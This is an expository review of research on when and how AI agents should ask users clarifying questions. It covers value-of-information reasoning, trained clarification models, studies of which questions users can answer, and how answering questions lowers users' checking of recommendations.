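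In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) argue that people have never had words for some of their preferences, a problem they call the articulability gap. For example, they write that consumers in 2006 could not have said they wanted to navigate a touchscreen phone by swiping, because they had never used a product that let them. Surveys and interviews pick up only what people can put into words. A language model learns from what people have written, so its training data lacks preferences that nobody has expressed, and De Freitas and colleagues hold that larger models will not change this. They recommend watching how people work around the faults of existing products.

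The argument concerns market research, and its central claim rests more on reasoning than on data. The example is also imperfect, because by 2006 many people had used touchscreens on cash machines and pocket computers. A model can still produce something nobody has requested by combining familiar features in a new way, and the user may recognise the result as what they wanted.

De Freitas and colleagues themselves describe something like this. When experienced car design managers looked at machine-generated designs, they began to state ideas about details, such as the slope of the hood, that they had noticed but never put into words. These managers had plenty of knowledge and a professional vocabulary but had lacked a concrete case to react to, so neither a lack of words nor a lack of knowledge quite explains their trouble.

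### Which explanation fits which gap

The two explanations mostly apply to different forms of the vocabulary gap, and the table shows which form each body of evidence bears on.

| Evidence | Form of gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lucchetti and colleagues, word swaps | Mismatched word | Only the words changed |
| Lucchetti and colleagues, clues | Missing distinction, in part | Students left out details such as rounding, sometimes because they had not noticed them |
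| Pădurean and colleagues | Missing distinction, in part | The coding recorded omissions but not their causes |
| Thorgeirsson and colleagues | Cannot separate them | Students who know more also know more terms |
| Anthropic's sessions | Mainly mismatched and missing words | Outsiders to programming lack its terms, and an unnoticed choice can pass as success |
| The Oxford trial | Missing distinction, loosely | Participants had the details but did not know which ones mattered |
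| Architects' prompts | Mismatched word | Correct professional terms failed |
| *ID.8* and *PromptCharm* | Missing word | Users had a style in mind but no name for it |
| Park and colleagues | Missing word and missing distinction | Users lack both the terms and the list of choices |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Missing distinction, at its extreme | The option does not exist yet |

People leave things out for several reasons. A student may know that a bill needs rounding and assume the model will do it. That is closer to delegation, and a better model makes it safer. The café owner, by contrast, didn't mention file formats because they had no opinion about them.

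The first explanation, that users lack the words, fits mismatched and missing words fairly well. The right word, or a picture in its place, can be enough when the user already knows the outcome and can recognise it. The second explanation, that users lack the knowledge behind the words, fits missing distinctions better, and the large coding and medical studies suggest that omissions cause more failures than wrong terms do. We can't infer the proportion for everyday requests from these studies, because the students had a button that ran the tests and the volunteers had a written scenario, so both started with far more information than the café owner had.

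No one seems to have run the simplest experiment on missing words yet. Researchers could show people a result they can't name, such as headings that stay put while the rows scroll, and ask them to get an agent to produce it. Half would learn the term first.

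## How should an agent decide whether to ask?

When a request leaves out something the agent needs, the agent can ask for it, whether the user lacked the word or never knew there was a choice. But each question takes the user's time, and a user who has to answer twenty might as well do the job themselves. According to decision theory, the agent should ask when it expects the answer to improve the result enough to justify asking.

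### What a question is worth

The expected improvement is called the value of information. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define it with a formula that in words is:

value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

Suppose an agent reads "lock the top row" and gives a probability of 0.6 to freezing the row so it stays in view, 0.3 to preventing edits and 0.1 to repeating the row on every printed page. A correct result scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If the agent acts at once, its best choice is to freeze the row, with an expected score of 0.6. If it first asks the shop owner which of the three he wants, and he answers reliably, it will get the task right, so the expected score is 1.0. Asking therefore adds 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, before any penalty for interrupting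 him. If the penalty is 0.1, the agent should ask, and if it is 0.5, the agent should guess.

A narrower question is worth less. If the agent asks "Should the row stay on the screen while you scroll?", the user says yes with probability 0.6, and the agent correctly freezes the row. If he says no, the agent chooses protection, the more likely of the two remaining readings, and is right with probability 0.75. The expected result is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9, so this question is worth 0.3. Asking whether he wants a thin line under the row is worth nothing, because he doesn't care. A question has value only if at least one possible answer would change what the agent does.

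All of this assumes the shop owner can answer correctly, but he may not be able to if the options use terms he doesn't know.

### When a wrong guess does damage

Now suppose the agent associates "lock" mainly with protection, so it assigns a probability of 0.6 to preventing edits, 0.3 to keeping the row in view and 0.1 to printing. It is about to email the file to four suppliers, who can't type in their delivery dates if the sheet is wrongly protected. That mistake is now worth −2, and the other mistakes are still worth 0.

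| Action without asking | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the row | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) | −0.2 |
| Freeze the row | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 | 0.3 |
| Repeat it when printing | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 | 0.1 |

If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is now to freeze the row, even though it thinks he is twice as likely to want protection. The value of asking rises from 0.4 to 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. If every mistake were irreversible and worth −2, all three actions would have negative expected results. The agent would then do better to leave the file alone, which has a result of 0, and asking would be worth the full 1.0.

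Asking is less valuable when mistakes are easy to correct. In the original example, suppose the shop owner would spot a wrong result within seconds and ask again, making even a wrong first attempt worth 0.9. Acting at once would then yield 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, and the question would be worth only 0.04. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt based on this reasoning, which tells the agent that it can commit to an answer sooner because the user will correct an off-topic one. This works only if the user notices the mistake, and the café owner didn't notice until the sign went up.

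The downsides of asking are harder to quantify. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, lists three: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the user's loss of trust in an agent that asks too much. The delay can be long. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports on Anthropic's study of its own staff, which found that about 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions with its model Claude was spent waiting for a person. One engineer compared the work to babysitting a child who sounds equally alarmed about an unopened juice box and a cut finger.

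Many systems avoid these calculations by asking whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that such thresholds need tuning for each task. They also object that other methods ignore how much more is at stake in a medical diagnosis than in a casual game. Their agents weigh the expected gain from each question against the user's effort in answering it.

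### Where the probabilities come from

How well the formula works depends on how accurate the agent's probabilities are. An agent that gives protection a probability of 0.95 will calculate that asking is worth 0.05 and go ahead without asking, even if four in ten people who use that phrase want something else. Researchers have tried several ways to estimate how uncertain an agent ought to be.

One is to measure information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 0 when one goal is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out:

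entropy = −(sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over all the possible goals)

The probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.30 bits. Asking whether the row should stay on the screen removes 0.97 bits on average, and asking whether to prevent edits removes 0.88. By the value formula, both questions are worth exactly 0.3. Information gain therefore ranks the first question higher even though it leads to no better result than the second, and it doesn't account for how much damage a mistake would do.

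A real agent can't list every goal a user might have. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on an agent's behalf, rewarding it for how much each exchange raised the probability of the user's true goal. In simulated customer service, an untrained version intervened 4.2 times per task, and the agent's success rate stayed at about 15 percent. The trained version intervened 1.3 times per task, and the success rate rose to 17.8 percent. Across five different agents, success improved by 3.7 percent with an average of 0.3 extra steps.

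In this model, the agent considers asking a question only after it has used a tool and seen the response. That works when an order lookup fails, but protecting the wrong cells produces no error, and an irreversible action will already have happened by the time the agent considers asking.

Another method compares the answers of several models. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has different language models answer the same request, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If the entropy is high, the request probably needs a clarifying question. *CLAIM* then tests several questions with simulated replies and chooses the one that makes the models agree most. This process produces training data, so the finished system needs only one model.

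However, agreement between models is weak evidence that a request is clear. Parikh's survey of one-word answers showed that models agree with one another far more than people do. If five models all take "lock" to mean protection, the entropy is zero, even though their users may be divided. Yang and colleagues recognise that models can agree on a request that lacks essential information, so they also have another model judge whether the request is complete.

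### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An agent may be unsure because the request is unclear or because the task is difficult. An agent shopping for a shirt could report low confidence because the user gave no size, or because forty shirts match a clear description. Only the missing size calls for a question, but a single confidence score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent score its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request before each step. The uncertainty score ranges from 0, when the request has exactly one correct interpretation, to 1, when critical details are missing. The agent must ask if this score is 0.5 or higher.

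He tested five models on shopping tasks and simulated household tasks, and made half of the tasks underspecified, for example by changing the goal to "put a mug somewhere". On the household tasks, his method did 73 percent better than using a single confidence score, on the standard measure that combines catching unclear requests and avoiding needless questions.

The absolute results are less impressive. Averaged over the five models, the agents were right about whether to ask 68 percent of the time on household tasks and 49 percent on shopping tasks, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. GPT-5.1 asked about only one in ten of the underspecified shopping requests. The extra scoring also seems to have distracted the agents slightly, because they averaged a 27.0 percent success rate across all the benchmarks, compared with 28.6 percent with the single score.

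### Rewarding useful questions

If prompting doesn't produce good judgement, training might. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained models with CIGAsk, which rewards the content of a question separately from the decision to ask it.

The reward for content is counterfactual, meaning that it compares what happened with what would have happened without the user's reply. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct final answer twice:

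reward = log(probability of the correct answer, given the reply) − log(probability without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward (before scaling) is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. In one example, a user asked for an "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covered both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked for more context, but the user only reworded the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

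The copy has to stay fixed because otherwise the reward changes as the model learns. When the model in training scored its own questions, the accuracy of its final answers fell from 0.795 to 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The reward for the decision uses labels that say whether each request was really ambiguous:

| Request | Model asked | Model did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
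| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

On 1,952 questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on 87 percent of the ambiguous questions and 26 percent of the clear ones. Without this training, the same model, prompted to choose between asking and answering, asked on 33 percent of the ambiguous questions and 41 percent of the clear ones. When trained without the reward for deciding whether to ask, it asked on only 17 percent of the ambiguous questions. When trained without the reward for content, it still asked often, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

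A rate of 26 percent leads to many unnecessary questions, because most requests in the dataset are clear. If 16 percent of requests are ambiguous, as in the dataset overall, about three in five of the model's questions are unnecessary. The reward table also gives an unnecessary question the same penalty as a missed ambiguity, whatever the task. Equal penalties may be reasonable for looking up figures, but an agent that emails suppliers needs different ones.

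Some questions are valuable mainly for what they let the agent ask next. Someone who writes "Help me work on this article" may want a summary in five bullet points, but the agent can't sensibly ask about bullet points before it knows they want a summary. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model by rewarding each question both for the information it brings in immediately and for how well the conversations that could follow it turn out. The trained model elicited missing information on more than 88 percent of vague requests.

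### Guessing from what similar users want

An agent can also use one answer to predict others. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) gives the example of a traveller planning a visit to an unfamiliar city. Visitors there tend to prefer either museums and historical sites or restaurants and cafés. She may not know which type she is, but she can choose between two places, and the agent can infer her other preferences from that choice.

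In their theoretical model, users belong to two groups with opposite tastes. A user makes *n* choices and departs from the group's taste on each of them with probability *p*. The tool asks about some of the choices and guesses the others. Each question costs the user as much as one wrong guess:

user's benefit = *n* − questions asked − wrong guesses

With ten choices and two groups of equal size, a tool that asks no questions gets half of the choices wrong, for a benefit of 5. If it asks about one choice, it can assume that the other nine follow the same pattern. Each guess is right if the guessed choice and the one it asked about both follow the group's taste or both depart from it. If each choice departs with probability *p*, the guess is right with probability (1 − *p*)² + *p*². At *p* = 0.1, that is 0.82, and the benefit rises to 9 × 0.82 = 7.4. At *p* = 0.4, it is 0.52, and the benefit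 falls to 4.7, so the tool should not ask. In this example, asking one question is worthwhile if *p* is below a third.

The result changes when one group is much larger. Suppose 90 percent of users belong to it and *p* is 0.1. Without asking, the tool follows the majority's taste on everything, for an average benefit of 8.2. Asking one question would lower this to 7.4. Even if the user gave an answer typical of the minority, the probability that they belong to it would rise only to one half, so the tool would gain nothing by changing its guesses. The tool therefore does best on average by asking nothing. It then gets nine of ten choices right for members of the majority and one of ten for members of the minority.

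A designer who cares more about the users who do worst can justify more questions, up to a point. Park, Donahue and Raghavan tested this on 5,000 people's preferences for ten kinds of sushi, counting each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Four questions gave the highest average benefit. With a strong enough concern for equality, asking about all ten was best.

The sushi data also show a weakness in judging questions one at a time. The average benefit didn't improve until the third question, so an agent that considered only the next question would never have asked the first.

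The theory assumes that the tool has the correct distribution of users' tastes, that every question is equally burdensome for every user, and that users know their own preference on each choice. A café owner who had never heard of file formats could not have answered a question about them, so a tool that only asked more often would not have helped.

### Teaching a model what to ask

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents* gives the most detailed account of how much missing information better questions can recover. M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs and broke each one into separate details, such as the colour of a car or the position of a cat. They hid between 1 and 15 of these details and had a model write a natural request from the rest. The assistant, a small model (Qwen3-8B), then questioned a simulated user who had the full description but answered only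 what it was asked. Afterwards, the assistant wrote a description of the picture, and another model counted how many of the hidden details it included.

The researchers used this count as the reward in training. They trained one version with a patient simulated user, who answered every question, and another with an impatient one, who could stop at any time. The table gives the percentage of hidden details recovered on 78 new pictures. In the tests that allowed questions, the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, and the user was patient.

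| Assistant | No questions | One question per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8 | 27.7 |
| Trained with a patient user | 13.6 | 78.2 |
| Trained with an impatient user | 18.2 | 76.4 |

The untrained assistant gained only 13 points from asking, so the chance to ask was of little use without good questions. Training hardly changed the scores when the assistants asked no questions, which means they had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. Training with an impatient user brought no clear advantage, even when the test user was also impatient.

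The trained assistants' questions were also 22 to 37 words longer, which probably explains part of the gain. Adjusting for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final descriptions reduced the advantage to between 6 and 17 points. This adjustment goes too far, because a description that contains more of the hidden details is bound to be longer.

The researchers also let the assistants decide when to stop asking, with up to two questions per hidden detail. The trained assistants asked too few questions. They got up to 4.8 fewer answers per picture than with a fixed number and recovered 7 to 13 points less. Their training had fixed the number of questions, so they had never practised deciding when to stop.

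The researchers then compared the untrained assistant with the patient-trained one in sessions with real people. The 76 participants each completed six sessions, 456 in total. In each session, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The system generated the picture once, at the end.

Participants answered an average of 2.8 questions with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. They read and wrote more in total, however, because each exchange was longer. The final pictures also came closer to the originals. Asking questions raised their similarity by 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.009 with the untrained one, on a computed scale where 1 means identical. The difference is statistically reliable, but participants weren't asked whether they could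 see it or were happier with the result.

Participants could see the target image throughout, so they could check it if the assistant asked about the background. They still left out details that mattered, so a good question can help people who have all the information but don't think to mention it. The student who wanted a hanging indent is in nearly the same position, with the layout clearly in mind. Someone whose preferences are still forming has no picture to check, and M R and colleagues say their conclusions need further testing for such cases.

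### Asking in the middle of a long task

An agent that asks a question halfway through a long job may have to stop work until the user replies. Pu and colleagues studied this problem with LHAW, a set of 285 underspecified tasks made from three existing benchmarks. They deleted one or two pieces of information from each task, then ran agents to see whether the missing information mattered. Agents always failed some tasks without it, sometimes succeeded at others, and could reliably work out what was missing in the rest.

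The researchers then gave the agents a tool for asking the user. A simulated user answered questions about the deleted information and told the agent to use its best judgement on everything else. The table shows three of the five models. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Attempts with a question (%) | Success without the tool (%) | Success with the tool (%) |
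|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools | GPT-5.2 | 97 | 42 | 74 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 39 | 71 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 44 | 65 |
| Office work | GPT-5.2 | 87 | 34 | 40 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 29 | 35 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 32 | 36 |
| Repairing code | GPT-5.2 | 81 | 69 | 91 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 79 | 79 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 73 | 72 |

With complete instructions, these models succeeded on 87 to 100 percent of the online-tool tasks, so asking recovered much, but not all, of the loss. On those tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained as much as GPT-5.2 with fewer than half as many questions. On code repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 gained 22 points. Newer models may strike a better balance, but these differences show that how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it chooses its questions.

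Pu and colleagues also made asking seem like a small or large burden by adding a note about the user to the agent's instructions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the online-tool tasks, with 300 attempts for each version of the instructions. Gain here means the increase in the share of intermediate goals the agent reached.

| What the note said about the user | Questions asked | Gain from asking (points) |
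|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

A note that made the user sound busy cut the number of questions by a third, and the gain from asking fell by more than a quarter. The 62 questions the agent dropped had added about 0.11 points each, compared with 0.13 for those it kept, so it was only slightly better than random at choosing which to drop. By contrast, the 80 extra questions it asked when the user was present added only 2.3 points in total, or about 0.03 each. Agents asked less often when they could work out the missing information themselves, so they had some sense of what mattered.

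A vague word can be worse than a missing detail. Some versions of the tasks replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file" instead of deleting it. Agents then often made a confident, wrong assumption, whereas a deleted detail could prompt them to ask. The shop owner's "lock" likewise stands in for a missing detail.

### How often deployed agents ask

CFA UK, a professional body for investment analysts, reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. When tasks are at their most complex, Claude Code's pauses for clarifying questions outnumber people's interruptions by more than two to one. Experienced users let it run without approving each action in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users.

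According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases, to gather diagnostic information in 21 percent, and to clarify a vague request in only 13 percent.

To learn how many more questions an agent should have asked, someone has to judge the requests themselves, because a log contains only the questions the agent did ask. Zhang and colleagues judged 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. When they gave such requests to seven models, the models asked a follow-up question less than 11 percent of the time, and larger models did no better than small ones.

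People sometimes supply the missing information without being asked. According to Darwin AI, users most often interrupted Claude Code to give it technical context it lacked, a reason that accounted for 32 percent. Those users knew what the agent was missing and had the words to tell it.

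## Which questions can a person answer without knowing the terms?

Suppose the agent asks the shop owner what he means by "lock" by writing, "Do you want frozen panes or sheet protection?" He said "lock" because he knows neither term, so he can only guess. He might choose protection because he wants to keep his headings from disappearing. The agent could instead ask, "Should the row stay in view while you scroll, or should nobody be able to change it?" This question offers the same options, but he can answer it without knowing what either one is called.

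*Answerability* is whether the user can give a correct and useful answer with the knowledge and words they have. The calculation of what a question is worth took it for granted. Asking which kind of "lock" he wanted was worth 0.4, before the cost of interrupting him. If there is a probability *u* that he can't answer and says so, the agent has to fall back on its best guess and gains nothing. With a cost of 0.05:

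net value = (1 − *u*) × 0.4 − 0.05

This is 0.31 if he is stuck one time in ten and 0.11 if he is stuck six times in ten. It reaches zero at *u* = 0.875, so asking is still worthwhile even if he answers "I don't know" quite often.

A confident wrong answer is worse. The agent gives up a guess that was right 60 percent of the time and does something the shop owner doesn't want. If he answers wrongly with probability *w*, and the agent follows every answer it gets:

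net value = 0.35 − 0.4*u* − *w*

A wrong answer is therefore two and a half times as bad as no answer. Even if he always answers, the question is not worth asking once more than 35 percent of his answers are wrong.

### How often people answer wrongly

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) measured this with online shoppers. Each participant chose a familiar category on Amazon and read the title and description of a random product from it. The product then disappeared, and the system tried to find it by asking whether particular features or terms were relevant to it. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure".

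In a group of 53 people who had just read a product's description, 73.1 percent of answers to questions about the product agreed with the description, 17.3 percent contradicted it and 9.6 percent were "not sure". If the shop owner's answers were equally unreliable, asking him would be worth about 0.14 instead of 0.35. Reading the description first should have made the questions easier, and nearly all the participants said they were easy to answer. A few questions got wrong answers almost every time, so poor wording probably caused some of the errors.

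People took longer when they were unsure (a median of 8.2 seconds), but wrong answers took about as long as right ones (5.1 and 4.7 seconds). An agent therefore can't rely on hesitation to detect mistakes.

When people in this group answered incorrectly, the system used the correct answer instead. With a second group of 48 people, it used the answers they gave, 12.2 percent of which were wrong. The second group answered an average of 21 questions per product, compared with 11.4 in the first group, and 66 percent found the system helpful, compared with 84 percent in the first.

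Error rates vary widely between studies. *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) reports a user study in which people answered correctly 95 percent of the time and were unsure 3.5 percent of the time. The study didn't compare technical and plain versions of the same question, so it doesn't show how many errors come from unfamiliar terms.

### Asking about the purpose

A reference interview is the conversation in which a librarian finds out what a visitor needs. The librarian often asks what the visitor is trying to do, then works out which of the library's terms fit the answer. In the "contact terminals" case in Taylor's study, the librarian supplied the candidates, and the visitor only had to recognise or reject them.

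The same approach could have helped the café owner. They could easily have answered "Where will you use the logo?", even though "Do you need a vector file?" would have meant nothing to them. Once the agent learned that the logo was for a sign two metres wide, it could have chosen the format itself. This works for a missing distinction because the user only has to describe their own situation. However, the agent has to recognise that the format matters before it will think to ask where the logo will be used.

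Search users also seem to prefer questions about purpose. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) studied 74.6 million occasions on which Microsoft's Bing showed a clarifying question above its results, with up to five answers to click. People clicked far more often when the question was "What are you trying to do?" than when it was "Which ... do you mean?" The relative difference was as large as 500 percent. These are averages over different searches, so some of the difference may come from what people were looking for, and a click doesn't show that the answer was right.

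People also tended to ignore clarifying questions about the kinds of queries where an answer would probably have helped most. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019) reports that the questions improved search results more for short queries than for long ones, and more for ambiguous queries, which have several meanings, than for queries with one meaning and several aspects. In the Bing data, people clicked less on questions about short queries and ambiguous ones. Zamani and colleagues suggest that results for the most common meaning were often already at the top, so people went straight to them. Users of a search page can skip a question, as *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out, but users whose agent has stopped to wait for an answer can't.

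### Offering answers to choose from

A question can be open, offer several answers or require a yes or no. M R and colleagues describe a design system that switches between these formats because they take different amounts of effort to answer. An open question can be the hardest for someone who lacks a word, because they have to produce the description they were already struggling with.

Yes-or-no questions are easy to answer, but they depend on the agent guessing well. Sekulić et al. (2024), in *Estimating the Usefulness of Clarifying Questions and Answers for Conversational Search*, classified exchanges by what they added to a search. In 32 percent of exchanges, neither the question nor the answer was useful. For example, someone looking for information on hobby stores was asked about opening hours and replied only "No". In 53 percent, the answer alone was useful. For example, a system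 asked someone interested in computer programming about coding bootcamps, and the wrong suggestion prompted them to say no and add that they wanted to know about careers.

Listing several answers lets users recognise the right one and can also show them that there is a choice. When Bing displayed a question about which version of Windows users wanted, they clicked Windows 10 over ten times as often as the other versions. Zamani and colleagues think that many of these users had assumed one version and noticed the ambiguity only after searching. The number of answers offered made little difference to how often people clicked.

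The layout did influence which answer they chose. Answers that took up more space got more clicks, and in some cases so did answers further to the left. If an agent describes protection in a full sentence and freezing in two words, more people may therefore choose protection. The list can also omit what the user wants. Three trained judges rated a sample of Bing's questions with their answers and gave only 6.4 percent the top rating, mostly because they could think of a meaning that the answers did not cover. If the shop owner wants the headings to repeat on every printed page and sees only freezing and protection, he needs a way to say "neither".

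In *Tell Me More!*, Qian, He and colleagues (2024) trained an agent's model to suggest answers along with its questions. If a user asks for "the best yoga class in my city", for example, the model should find out which city and what "best" means. The trained model recovered more than 70 percent of the most important missing details. But GPT-4 played the user in the training conversations, so the model could not learn from them which suggestions a person would fail to understand.

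Pictures can avoid words altogether. *Asking Multimodal Clarifying Questions in Mixed-Initiative Conversational Search* (2024) proposes adding images to questions, on the hypothesis that people would then give more informative answers. In *Do Images Clarify?*, Siro, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2026) caution that the known benefits of images are in how well a system finds documents, not in how well people answer. A picture of a spreadsheet with its headings still showing at row 300 would probably help the shop owner, but it comes close to showing him a finished result instead of asking him a question.

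### When a bad question is worse than none

*Asking Clarifying Questions*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues, reports a study in which 89 people searched the web while the system showed them questions of different quality. One task was to plan a visit to Bellevue, Washington. A good question asked which Bellevue they were interested in and listed five. A poor one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

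Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* that poor questions lowered both search performance and satisfaction. Asking a good question afterwards partly offset this, but people did better, and took less time, when the system showed only good questions. Even questions of middling quality did harm, and leaving people to search without help might be better.

Users' approval is not a reliable guide to quality. Aliannejadi and colleagues describe a study of voice search in which clarifying questions improved people's experience even when the results got no better.

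### What makes a question answerable

The most detailed study of which questions users can answer concerns reports of software problems. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took 500 such reports and had GPT-5 write versions that left out some kinds of information. A coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent on 700 of these versions.

To find out which omissions mattered most, the researchers calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the facts it is based on. Information about the error, such as the message a program shows when it fails, had the highest value (0.183), followed by details of how to build the solution (0.098) and a description of what should happen instead (0.057). The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative.

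The researchers also examined 112 very incomplete reports and concluded that people don't usually omit what matters most. In the paper's text, the expected behaviour is missing from 65 percent of these reports and the error information from 33 percent, but a table in the paper swaps the two figures. If the table is right, people most often leave out the error information, which is what the agent most needs.

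GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano then wrote questions about the incomplete reports. A question counted as answerable if the complete report contained the information it asked for and the incomplete one did not. GPT-5 acted as the judge. Answerable questions had four traits, although the differences were small:

| What the question asks for | Answerable example | Unanswerable example |
|---|---|---|
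| Evidence the user can share | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| A precise value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| The smallest useful piece | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
| Something the user can do or see | "Run pytest -v and share output" | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

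None of these traits guarantees plain language. Someone who has never heard of a stack trace, the list of steps a program was carrying out when it crashed, can't share one. The last answerable example avoids this problem, because a user can copy the command "pytest -v" without knowing what it does. A screenshot requires even less knowledge. One from the shop owner showing row 300 with no headings in sight would give the agent a good clue to what he wanted.

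The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters. They rewarded it equally for four things: not asking for information already in the report, avoiding stock questions, asking answerable questions, and asking about information that affects success. They then tested it on 250 incomplete reports, using the same coding agent for every repair.

| Who asked the questions | Problems solved (%) | Questions per report |
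|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, no reward for answerability | 24.4 | 2.5 |
| CLARITI, no reward for importance | 32.0 | 2.2 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6 | – |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three reports, so in practice it did equally well with 41 percent fewer questions. In one case, about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5's questions included whether the spaces came from "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting software that few users would know. In another case, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and CLARITI asked none.

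Without the reward for answerability, nearly all the benefit disappeared. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's input, but their figures only partly support this. Removing the reward lowered the share of answerable questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. GPT-5 nano's share was also 0.34, yet its questions led to noticeably more solved problems. Even with the reward removed, the agent did slightly better than with no questions. The reward clearly mattered for training, but the experiment doesn't show why.

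The researchers used documents to judge whether a question could be answered, and did not ask any users. They acknowledge that real users might do better or worse. A user can look up their Python version even if the complete report never mentions it. But a user who wrote an incomplete report may not know what the complete one says, or may not understand the question.

### What does "unknown" mean?

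Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a similarly low rate of useful answers in *Clarify-Then-Search*. They built 518 pairs of queries from searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. One query in each pair was complete, and the other left out details such as the time, place or purpose. A model generated one to three questions from the incomplete query. A second model played the user and answered them from the complete query. A third rewrote the incomplete query using only those answers, and a research agent then searched with the rewritten query.

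When the system could ask only one question, the simulated user replied "unknown" 60 to 70 percent of the time, depending on which of seven models was asking. Questions that asked only about location got that reply most often, 75 to 87 percent of the time. More questions helped. When GPT-5.2 asked three questions instead of one, the share of searches with no usable answer fell from 62 to 19 percent.

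However, the simulated user had to reply "unknown" whenever the complete query did not state the answer, so the reply doesn't show that a user failed to understand the question. Suppose the complete query asks for the best universities in Europe for a master's degree in AI. If the system asks about the budget, the simulated user replies "unknown", although a real applicant would probably have a figure in mind. The benchmark measures whether the query states a preference, so it can't show whether a user would find a word unfamiliar. If the question contained a term that most applicants don't know, the model could still interpret it and would answer if the query stated the answer.

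A higher rate of "unknown" replies also doesn't always mean a smaller improvement. A single question raised the quality of the final answers from 19.4 to between 22.5 and 26.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the most "unknown" replies, at 70 percent, yet it improved the score about twice as much as Qwen3, which got 62 percent. One decisive answer may help more than several minor ones. Huang and colleagues still have good reason to warn against routine questions about location, which sound sensible but often add nothing.

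### Answering can make people check less

Questions can do harm even when people find them easy to answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, each with three firm requirements. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences, each with two plainly described options. It then gave a recommendation of about 200 words that followed their answers. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one of the requirements.

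In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant asked whether participants wanted to install it themselves. If they said yes, it could recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
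| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Among people who had answered the assistant's questions, 60 percent accepted a faulty recommendation when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 percent when it concerned something else. They were also less likely to point out the fault when it was related to one of the questions.

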